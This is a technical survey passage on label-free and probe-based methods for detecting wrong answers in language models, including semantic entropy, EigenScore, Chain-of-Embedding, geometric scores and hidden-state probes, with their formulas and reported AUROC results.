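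*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* proposes TrustVLM, which uses distance in feature space to detect errors. Vision-language classifiers such as CLIP turn the picture and each class name into vectors and choose the class whose name is closest to the picture, rather than using a fixed final layer. Some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing pictures with other pictures than with words, so TrustVLM also measures how similar the picture is to an average of example pictures from the predicted class. It combines this similarity with the model's original confidence.

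The check needs no training, but like the Mahalanobis score, it needs example pictures for each class. The paper reports AUROC gains of up to 9.14% over existing methods. Its tests measure whether TrustVLM recognises wrong answers, not whether it detects unfamiliar pictures.

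## Scoring a language model's answers without labels

The simplest score for image classifiers is the maximum softmax probability. Its counterpart in language models is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A low probability is only weak evidence that the answer is false, because the probability of a correct answer is split among its different wordings. Models can also be confidently wrong, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. Label-free scores have made progress on the wording problem, but much less on confident errors.

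The scores below are meant to detect errors in a model's answers. They differ in compute mainly because some need more generations than others. A generation is the writing of one complete answer, token by token.

### Token probabilities and entropy

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms over the answer's $T$ tokens:

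$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token given everything before it. Both answers now have a perplexity of 1.11, and a higher perplexity means a more uncertain answer. The correction assumes that length is unrelated to uncertainty, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* isn't always true. In a trivia quiz where the reference answers are short, a long answer may well be more uncertain.

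Perplexity ignores the tokens that the model did not choose. Entropy includes them, by taking the whole vocabulary at each step:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v}$$

Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty tokens share that 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65, although the chosen token's probability is the same. Averaging the entropy $H_t$ over the steps gives a score for the answer.

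Both scores need only the logits from a single generation. Apart from sensitivity to wording, their main weakness is that they weight every token equally, while the truth of an answer may depend on one name or number. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to nineteen tokens of a twenty-token answer and 0.2 to the remaining one, a person's name, the answer's perplexity is 1.09. It therefore looks more reliable than an answer with probability 0.9 for every token, which has a perplexity of 1.11.

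### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to randomly sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. The simplest version, lexical similarity, measures how many words the answers share, so it penalises answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, compares meanings instead. It uses no hidden states, but it is the standard output-based baseline for scores that use them.

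The method has three steps. The model first generates $M$ answers. A second, smaller model then checks every pair and puts two answers in the same cluster if each one implies the other. It reads the question along with the answers, because "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities within each cluster $c$ and computes the entropy over clusters:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

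In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy over these three answers is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so the method estimates the entropy from the clusters in a sample of answers.

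The method requires $M$ generations plus the comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough and that the comparisons took little compute, since the second model had only 1.5 billion parameters. They also labelled 300 generations by hand to check the clustering, which was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% on CoQA (questions about a supplied passage).

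In the original experiments, which used OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy was a better predictor of correct answers on TriviaQA and CoQA than ordinary entropy, length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and P(True), which involves asking the model whether its proposed answer is true. The advantage grew with model size. OPT is now obsolete, so the size of the advantage matters less than the method, which later researchers kept as a baseline.

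Semantic entropy works best for short factual answers. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may use different steps, so neither implies the other and the method counts them as a disagreement. A more serious problem is that the method scores a wrong answer as reliable if the model gives it every time.

### Spread of hidden states across samples

Clustering treats two answers as either the same or different, and it needs a second model to decide. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure agreement by degree, using the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. Their score, EigenScore, starts from $K=10$ sampled answers. For each answer it takes the hidden state of the last token in the middle layer as a summary of the whole sentence, and places these vectors side by side in a matrix $Z$. It then computes

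$$\Sigma=Z^{\top}JZ,\qquad E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The matrix $J$ subtracts the average of each vector's entries from every entry in that vector. $\Sigma$ is a $K\times K$ matrix of how closely each pair of answers aligns, and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues after adding $\alpha=0.001$ to each diagonal entry to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

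The eigenvalues describe how many different directions the answers take. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $s$, the eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$ before adding $\alpha$. They are 1.99 and 0.01 if the answers nearly match ($s=0.99$), and 1.2 and 0.8 if the answers have little in common ($s=0.2$). When answers agree, one eigenvalue is large and the others are tiny, and the logarithm of a tiny eigenvalue is very negative.

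With three samples, eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 have natural logarithms of 0, −4.61 and −4.61, which average −3.07. Eigenvalues of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 have logarithms of 0, −0.22 and −0.51, which average −0.24. The answers in the second set disagree more, so their score is higher and the model's answer is more doubtful.

One of the paper's case studies shows what hidden states can add. Asked from whom the United States won its independence, LLaMA-7B answered variously "britain", "england" and "great britain". Perplexity, length-normalised entropy and lexical similarity all wrongly flagged the answer as a hallucination. EigenScore gave −2.23, well below the threshold of −1.74, and correctly let it pass. (The paper's printed scores match base-10 logarithms, so they are not on the same scale as the three-sample example.)

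The main experiments, also history by now, used LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question-answering datasets. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA rely on what the model learned in training. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not match the reference answer closely enough. The AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, with a separate language model judging the match, were:

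| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Energy | 0.517 | 0.451 | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore's lead is large on the two datasets with passages, small on Natural Questions and absent on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. Such short answers have little variation in wording to correct for, and perplexity from a single generation does as well as EigenScore with ten samples. Chen and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.712 for EigenScore and 0.649 for semantic entropy on CoQA, using five samples from LLaMA-7B. They took the semantic entropy figure from another paper, so this comparison is less reliable than those in the table.

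EigenScore takes about as much compute as any method that samples ten answers, because the matrix calculation adds very little. It also requires access to the model's hidden states. Its characteristic failure is to miss an error that the model repeats in every sample. In another case study, the model was asked who has won the most Stanley Cups and answered "the detroit red wings" every time. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens, but the EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for a correct answer that the model repeated in every sample.

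Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by borrowing from ReAct, the OOD method that caps high activations. During generation, they clip the highest and lowest 0.2% of activations in the penultimate layer, hoping the model will give more varied answers when it is wrong. This raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points across the scores and datasets they tried. With clipping, EigenScore changes the hidden states from which the model generates its answers, as well as measuring them.

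### The path through the layers

Sampling ten answers is expensive when each one is a long piece of reasoning. Chain-of-Embedding uses a single generation, and compares hidden states between layers instead of between answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. This gives one vector per layer, $h_0$ to $h_L$, which together trace a path from the input embedding to the final layer. For each step along the path, they measure the distance covered and the change in direction:

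$$M_l=\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|,\qquad A_l=\arccos\frac{h_{l+1}^{\top}h_l}{\|h_{l+1}\|\,\|h_l\|}$$

In tests with Qwen2-7B, correct answers tended to have longer paths and smaller changes of direction, relative to the distance and angle between the two ends. The score CoE-R combines the two:

$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A_l}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. For example, a two-step path from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (1, 2) is straight and has a CoE-R of 0. Moving the middle point to (3, 3) keeps the angles the same but adds a long detour, which raises CoE-R to 0.96.

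An extreme value of one ingredient can swamp the other, so the paper also offers CoE-C. It treats each step as a complex number with length $M_l$ and angle $A_l$, averages these numbers and takes the length of the result:

$$\text{CoE-C}=\left|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}M_l\,e^{iA_l}\right|$$

Besides being steadier than CoE-R, CoE-C depends on how much the angles differ from one another, not on how large they are. A path that turned by 80° at every step would score the same as one that turned by 10° at every step, if the two paths' steps were equally long. Wang and colleagues argue that larger angles still lower the score in practice.

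Their experiments covered seven models, from Llama2-7B to Qwen2-72B, and six datasets in four domains, with exact match to the reference answer as the test of correctness. There were ten label-free baselines. These are the average AUROCs over the seven models for the new scores and three of the baselines:

| Score | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.653 | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.587 |
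| Entropy | 0.661 | 0.552 | 0.549 | 0.590 |
| EigenScore | 0.479 | 0.519 | 0.525 | 0.593 |
| CoE-R | 0.694 | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.665 |
| CoE-C | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.650 |

The gain over the baselines is consistent, but results outside mathematics are still modest. EigenScore, which had led in its developers' own tests, fell below chance on mathematics. Each of these methods looks best in the paper that introduced it, which is a reason to wait for the independent re-tests in a later section before judging them.

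The averages also hide a failure on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, where CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, meaning that it rated wrong answers as more reliable than right ones more often than not. CoE-C reached 0.772 on the same answers. When Wang and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately, one scored 0.749 and the other 0.289, so adding them together was worse than using the first alone. An engineer could reverse a score that ran backwards, but would need labelled answers to discover the problem. The choice of sign in the formula also rests on a comparison of answers already marked right or wrong, which was examined most closely on one model. So although the score can be computed without labels, an engineer would probably need them before trusting it on a new model.

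Chain-of-Embedding added about a millisecond of computation per answer with Llama3-8B, compared with 12.6 seconds to generate the answer. Wang and colleagues reported that the softmax computation for output-based scores took a further 10.3 seconds, which is hard to accept as a general figure. More recently, Liu and colleagues found that computing perplexity added about 3% to the generation time per token, so Chain-of-Embedding saves little time over perplexity in a reasonable implementation.

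*D-Score* (2026) is another method that scores an answer from a single generation. It uses the singular values of the hidden states, which indicate how many dimensions the states effectively occupy. The paper defines a hallucination as text with at least one claim that is false or uncertain according to the model's internal knowledge, so a false claim does not count if the model is confident in it. This definition makes the task better suited to internal signals, but detecting hallucinations in this sense is not the same as detecting false answers.

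### Treating the vocabulary as a set of classes

In *INSIDE*, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to apply an OOD score, energy, to a language model. They averaged the energy of each token over the answer and got an AUROC of 0.517 on CoQA and 0.451 on SQuAD. Chance is 0.5, so the direct transfer failed on both datasets. Liu and colleagues had more success with two adapted scores, NCI and fDBD, which use the geometry of the final layer.

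For a language model, the vocabulary tokens replace the classes, $z$ is the hidden state that enters the language head, and $\hat c$ is the token with the highest logit at a given step. Liu and colleagues compute a score at every step and average the scores over the answer.

The score NCI measures how closely the feature points towards the weight vector of that token:

$$s_{\text{NCI}}=\frac{(z-\mu)^{\top}w_{\hat c}}{\|z-\mu\|}$$

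The vector $\mu$ should be the average feature over the training data, which is impractical to compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, arguing that a well-trained classifier's average feature lies near the point of greatest uncertainty. Calculating this point requires only the weights and offsets of the language head. In the small Llama model they used, the offsets are all zero, so the point is the origin and NCI reduces to the largest logit divided by the length of the feature. With this substitute, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 on commonsense questions. When they used the average feature over the questions' training set instead, the AUROC was 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity.

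The other score, fDBD, measures how far the feature lies from the boundaries where another token would overtake the current favourite:

$$s_{\text{fDBD}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\frac{f_{\hat c}-f_c}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|\;\|z-\mu\|}$$

The sum runs over $k$ alternative tokens. A logit gap of 2 corresponds to a distance of 2 if the two tokens' weight vectors are 1 apart, but only 0.5 if they are 4 apart, because the gap then changes faster as $z$ moves. A small distance means a slight change in the feature would have changed the token. Features from wrong answers lay closer to the boundaries on average and had lower NCI scores.

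To reduce the noise from irrelevant tokens, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the sum to the most likely alternatives. This helped only slightly. On commonsense questions, the AUROC was 0.682 with the whole vocabulary, 0.692 with the best 1,000 alternatives and 0.686 with only the runner-up. They chose $k$ on a labelled training subset, so only the version with the whole vocabulary is label-free in full. That version appears below, for the two models in the main experiments:

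| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| CoE-C | 0.588 | 0.607 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.755 | 0.720 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

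CSQA contains commonsense questions, and GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematics problems. In all three, the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, and only the final answer is graded. NCI and fDBD beat perplexity in every column, by 0.015 to 0.097. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the better scores mean little, especially on AQuA, which has only 254 questions.

Semantic entropy may have been at a disadvantage because it used only three samples per question. Liu and colleagues tried up to ten samples with SelfCheckGPT, another agreement method, and it barely improved, but they did not try this with semantic entropy. They attribute the poor performance of agreement methods here to the many valid ways of reasoning towards the same answer.

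Further tests covered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model (which activates only part of its network for each token), Mistral-7B and a Llama model without instruction tuning. fDBD beat perplexity in all of them. NCI did too, except on GSM8K with the 32-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.758 and perplexity scored 0.769. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, NCI scored 0.682 and perplexity 0.638. Both new scores added about 2% to generation time and worked equally well when the model sampled tokens at random. But their advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, as EigenScore's did, because answers there are only a few tokens long.

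These results support transferring OOD scores to language models, though only for the two scores that Liu and colleagues adapted. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) draw the same parallel in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treating detection as a hypothesis test. Both approaches link OOD detection to hallucination detection through the model's uncertainty, so neither has an obvious way to detect errors about which the model is not uncertain.

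### Errors that a model repeats

Scores based on agreement, by definition, can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. All the samples fall into one cluster, so semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, and a correct answer can at best tie with the wrong one. Taking more samples doesn't help if they all give the same answer. If 80% of the correct answers are also unanimous, the wrong answer ties with those and looks more reliable than the remaining 20%. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for such errors is 0.40, which is worse than chance.

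*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formally splits uncertainty about meaning into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in answers under one given model, and the paper shows that semantic entropy measures exactly this. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and estimating it would require averaging over many plausible settings of the weights. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood has almost no aleatoric uncertainty about it, though differently trained models might disagree.

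Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They then tested detectors on four models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. One version of each test contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with the same number of errors in both. The ranges below are AUROCs over the four models and two datasets:

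| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was the best label-free detector of inconsistent errors, but it was close to or below chance on self-consistent ones. A few values were just above 0.5, which is possible because the entropy is estimated and the estimate need not be exactly zero for every unanimous answer. Token probability also did much worse on self-consistent errors, as expected if the model is sure of them. The probes, which use labelled answers, also did worse on these errors, but their performance fell less, so the hidden states contain some evidence of these errors that agreement between answers does not reveal.

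The problem may grow as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but agreement-based scores missed a greater share of them. None of the nine is a current frontier model, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues.

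The strict definition probably understates the difficulty. It counts a model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples as inconsistent, but if each sample has equal weight, the semantic entropy is only 0.24, lower than in the example where the model was fairly sure of Paris. Agreement still detects the many errors that vary between samples, and it is a poor guide only when a user treats unanimity as proof that an answer is correct.

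Information from outside the model could help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, which fits the account of epistemic uncertainty. It is less clear whether Chain-of-Embedding or the geometric scores can detect these errors from a single model. Neither measures agreement, so self-consistent errors don't defeat them by definition, but Tan and colleagues did not test them. The geometric scores depend on gaps between logits, as token probabilities do, so they probably miss at least some of these errors too.

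## Training a small classifier on a frozen language model

When a model repeats an error across samples, checking whether the samples agree misses it, but a probe can sometimes catch it. The probe's quality depends on where its training labels come from. It may also learn a pattern that merely correlates with errors in its training data, and so can fail on other data, even with the same model.

### Building a probe

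Suppose an engineer wants a probe that flags wrong answers to trivia questions, and needs to mark several thousand of the frozen model's answers as right or wrong. Software usually does this by comparing each answer with a reference. Plain text matching takes little compute but rejects some correct answers because of their wording. A second language model can judge meaning instead, but its mistakes end up in the training labels.

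The next choice is which hidden state to read. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers, so a twenty-token answer produces 640 hidden states of 4,096 entries each. Many probes use only one, typically at the last token, where attention can draw on the whole answer.

The best layer to probe varies by model and dataset. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, fitted probes to every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was 12, 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset, and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. The average AUROC was 0.952 using the best layer in each case, 0.941 always using the middle layer, and 0.918 always using the last. Picking the layer by its score on the test answers will overstate the probe's quality, so the choice should use training data only.

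The usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds an offset $b$ and turns the result into a probability that the answer is wrong:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w^{\top}h-b)}$$

With $y_i=1$ for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

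The first part penalises confident mistakes on the $N$ training answers. The second, called L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small. This matters because with 4,096 weights and only 1,000 training answers, some choice of weights will perfectly separate almost any labels, even random ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, making the L2 penalty a thousand times stronger raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957.

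The engineer then tests the probe on questions not used in training. All answers to one question should go in either the training set or the test set, or the probe may simply learn to identify the question. Lee and colleagues found that with up to 200 labelled examples, a method that first reduces the hidden state to three numbers worked better than regression on the full hidden state, but regression worked better with 500 or more.

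### Four sources of labels

Many later probes are based on SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they gave OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B statements already labelled true or false, rather than the models' own answers, and recorded hidden states from five layers between the 16th and the last. For each layer they trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each network has about 1.1 million parameters, so it adds almost nothing to the time a model with 7 billion parameters needs to process the statement. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so the network could not succeed by remembering facts about the test topic.

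*Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that SAPLMA's training statements were all affirmative, and that linear classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. A probe that had learned to associate "Paris" with "France" would accept both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Training on both kinds of statement about one topic fixed this, and the resulting classifier also worked on other topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which rebuilt SAPLMA and applied it to altered statements, is more pessimistic, arguing that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

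Semantic entropy probes need no marked answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had the model write one greedy answer to each training question and saved a hidden state from it. They then drew ten random samples for the same question and computed the semantic entropy from those. They labelled each entropy "high" or "low", using the threshold that leaves the least variation within the two groups. For entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.7, the threshold falls between 0.2 and 1.5. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

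After training, the probe needs one generation instead of ten. It has one weight per entry of the hidden state plus an offset, or 4,097 parameters for Llama 2-7B, and takes almost no time to run. One version uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, so it can estimate uncertainty before the model writes anything. Across four question-answering datasets, the probes predicted which answers were wrong on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as the sampling methods, which require much more computation.

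The labels also limit which errors such a probe can find. An error that the model repeats in all ten samples gets the label "low", the same as a reliable answer. A probe that reproduces its labels more accurately will therefore miss more of these errors.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) presents the attention-based modules covered in MBZUAI's article. These modules, called uncertainty quantification heads, are small transformers that read attention maps and logits. A second language model labels individual claims in longer answers as supported or hallucinated, and the modules learn to predict those labels. Because they assess claims separately, they are useful for biographies and other texts that are partly right. Each module has 10 to 20 million parameters, and ready-made versions exist for Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 models. Artem Shelmanov, the lead author, describes them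 as a compact replacement for much larger reward models (separate networks trained to judge answers).

Gnosis, described in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025), is larger than a typical probe and uses much more of the model's internal activity. It takes the final-layer hidden state of every token in the question and answer, and compresses the sequence to a fixed length, such as 192 positions. It also shrinks the attention map of every head in every layer to a fixed grid, such as 256 by 256. One small network summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention maps, and a third combines the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. The three networks together have about 5 million parameters.

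The labels come from matching answers to reference answers. The training data had two answers to each of about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and one answer to each of 40,000 trivia questions. For the largest model in the study, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two A100 processors and cost about $25.

| Method | Source of labels | What it reads | Added parameters | Added time per answer |
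|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Statements of known truth | One hidden state | About 1.1 million | Negligible |
| Semantic entropy probe | Agreement among ten samples | One hidden state | About 4,000 for a 7B model | Almost none |
| Uncertainty quantification heads | A judging language model | Attention maps and logits | 10–20 million | Small, by MBZUAI's description |
| Gnosis | Match with a reference answer | Final-layer hidden states and all attention maps | About 5 million | About 25 ms |

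Gnosis took 25 milliseconds whether the limit on answer length was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while a reward model with 8 billion parameters took 930 and 2,465 milliseconds respectively. The Gnosis figure presumably leaves out some of the work, because the time needed to produce and shrink an attention map must grow with length. At 12,000 tokens, a single map has up to 144 million entries. Common fast implementations of attention never store the whole map, so reading it may also slow down the language model.

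Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with other detectors on answers from a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, was not part of the training data:

| Detector | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the logits | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
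| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On MMLU-Pro, which was new material, the ordinary probe lost its advantage and did worse than entropy, which needs no training. Gnosis still led there, but its AUROC was well below its value on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, beat Gnosis on the small model's trivia answers (0.90 to 0.87) and on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics (0.92 to 0.85). Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so a current judge would probably score higher.

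Gnosis came close to its best accuracy from only the first 40% of an answer, although it was trained only on complete answers. A system could therefore use it to stop a long calculation that is going wrong. Its ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 across the four models and three kinds of question in the main results.

### Whether simple probes are enough

Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude from these results that the evidence of an error is spread over the whole answer and that a single hidden state misses much of it. Lee and colleagues argue that simple probes suffice, but they worked in a different setting, in which a model reads ready-made factual and hallucinated answers instead of writing its own. They tested three models on each of three datasets, TruthfulQA and the dialogue sets HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial.

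The average hidden state is $\mu_0$ for factual examples and $\mu_1$ for hallucinated ones. The difference $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the mean shift. The simplest probe scores a new example by how far its hidden state lies along $\delta$, which reduces about 4,000 entries to one number.

How well that number works depends on the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers have normal distributions with the same variance, and the means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random right answer's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, in the same units. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

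$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Means one standard deviation apart give 0.76, and two give 0.92. A detector can thus have a respectable AUROC while the two groups overlap heavily. Lee and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.52, for which the formula gives 0.86. The actual AUROC was 0.834, close to the prediction even though the distributions were not quite normal.

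The other classifiers did better, and these are their averages over the nine combinations:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| SAPLMA's network | 0.919 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| CLAP, an attention-based probe across layers | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Network with one layer of 256 units | 0.952 |
| LayerMix, an average of five regressions | 0.954 |

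The mean shift is limited because it ignores how the entries of the hidden state vary together. Suppose the first entry contains the error signal plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The second entry has the same average for right and wrong answers, so the mean shift gives it no weight, even though subtracting it from the first would cancel the noise.

Linear discriminant analysis makes such corrections by using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the two groups. For vectors with 4,096 entries, that matrix has more than 8 million distinct values to estimate from a few thousand examples. The shrinkage version reduces the estimation error by pulling the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. It closed about 73% of the gap between the mean shift and penalised logistic regression, so most of the gap does not seem to require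 a curved boundary between right and wrong answers.

The small neural network supports this conclusion, because it can learn curved boundaries but its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in every combination. SAPLMA's lower score therefore probably reflects weaker regularisation. None of the twelve more elaborate designs that Lee and colleagues built improved on logistic regression either, although these were meant to test particular ideas about geometry, not to compete with the best published systems.

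They also conclude that the mean shift is necessary, because detection fell to 0.499 when they removed the direction $\delta$ from the hidden states. This result is limited evidence for that conclusion, since removing $\delta$ makes the two averages equal in every direction, which leaves a linear classifier with very little to use. Detection would likely fall to near chance however complex the remaining differences were.

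The larger limitation is that results on ready-made answers may not hold for answers the model writes itself. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, the best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made answers. The mean-shift direction from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, and it was almost at right angles to the direction computed from the model's own answers. The experiment shows only that this direction fails on the model's own answers. A probe refitted on those answers could still work.

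The evidence therefore supports simple probes for judging ready-made text, but not yet for judging a model's own answers, which matter more in practice. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested on the model's own answers, and the complex design performed clearly better. But their comparison changed the size of the network, the number of tokens and the signals all at once, so it doesn't show which of these produced the gain. Adding a strongly penalised regression on the best middle layer to the same test would help.

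### Class statistics against trained heads

Like the Mahalanobis score, the mean shift and discriminant analysis need labels but no gradients. On the ready-made answers, the better of the two came within 0.032 of logistic regression, which is trained with gradients.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) makes a fuller comparison on intent classification, the task of deciding what a prompt is about so that a system can send it to a suitable model. This task differs from error detection because a prompt's words usually reveal whether it concerns mathematics or code, but not whether the model will answer it correctly. The accuracies below therefore cannot be used to estimate how many errors a similar detector would catch, but they do show what gradient training gains and loses when both kinds of classifier use the internal signals of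 the same frozen model.

The training-free method VecStat records the mean and variance of each feature entry over a prompt's tokens. It compares these with reference values for each class and picks the closest class. NormStat is cheaper and uses only the lengths of the feature vectors. It can't distinguish (3, 4) from (4, 3), because both have length 5. The trained alternatives are a linear classifier and small neural networks on features from the last block, fitted to the same labelled prompts. These are accuracies in per cent for Qwen3-8B, with the cosine version of VecStat and a network that reads the average feature:

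| Test | VecStat | NormStat | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 99.3 | 56.4 | 100.0 |
| Seven fields of mathematics, average | 54.8 | 33.3 | 79.1 |
| Mathematics from a new collection | 94.2 | 92.9 | 77.3 |
| The same problems, lightly disguised as code | 78.6 | 36.1 | 12.7 |
| The same problems, moderately disguised | 54.8 | 27.0 | 4.2 |
| The same problems, heavily disguised | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

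Training helped when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as algebra and number theory. The trained network did much worse when the prompts differed from its training data. Chen, Yang and Hayou suggest that it had learned a boundary based on vocabulary, so adding programming terms to a mathematics problem changed how the network classified it. VecStat also gave better estimates for prompts that mixed mathematics and code. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, its typical error in the estimated share of mathematics was 0.09 or 0.12, depending on whether mathematics or code came first, compared with 0.18 or 0.25 for the trained network.

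Training-free methods aren't always more robust. With Llama-3.2-1B, a trained network that read only the last token got 98.9% of the new mathematics collection right, while VecStat got less than 79%. The training-free methods used features from all the linear modules in the model and the trained ones used only the last block, so some of the difference may come from the choice of layers rather than from training.

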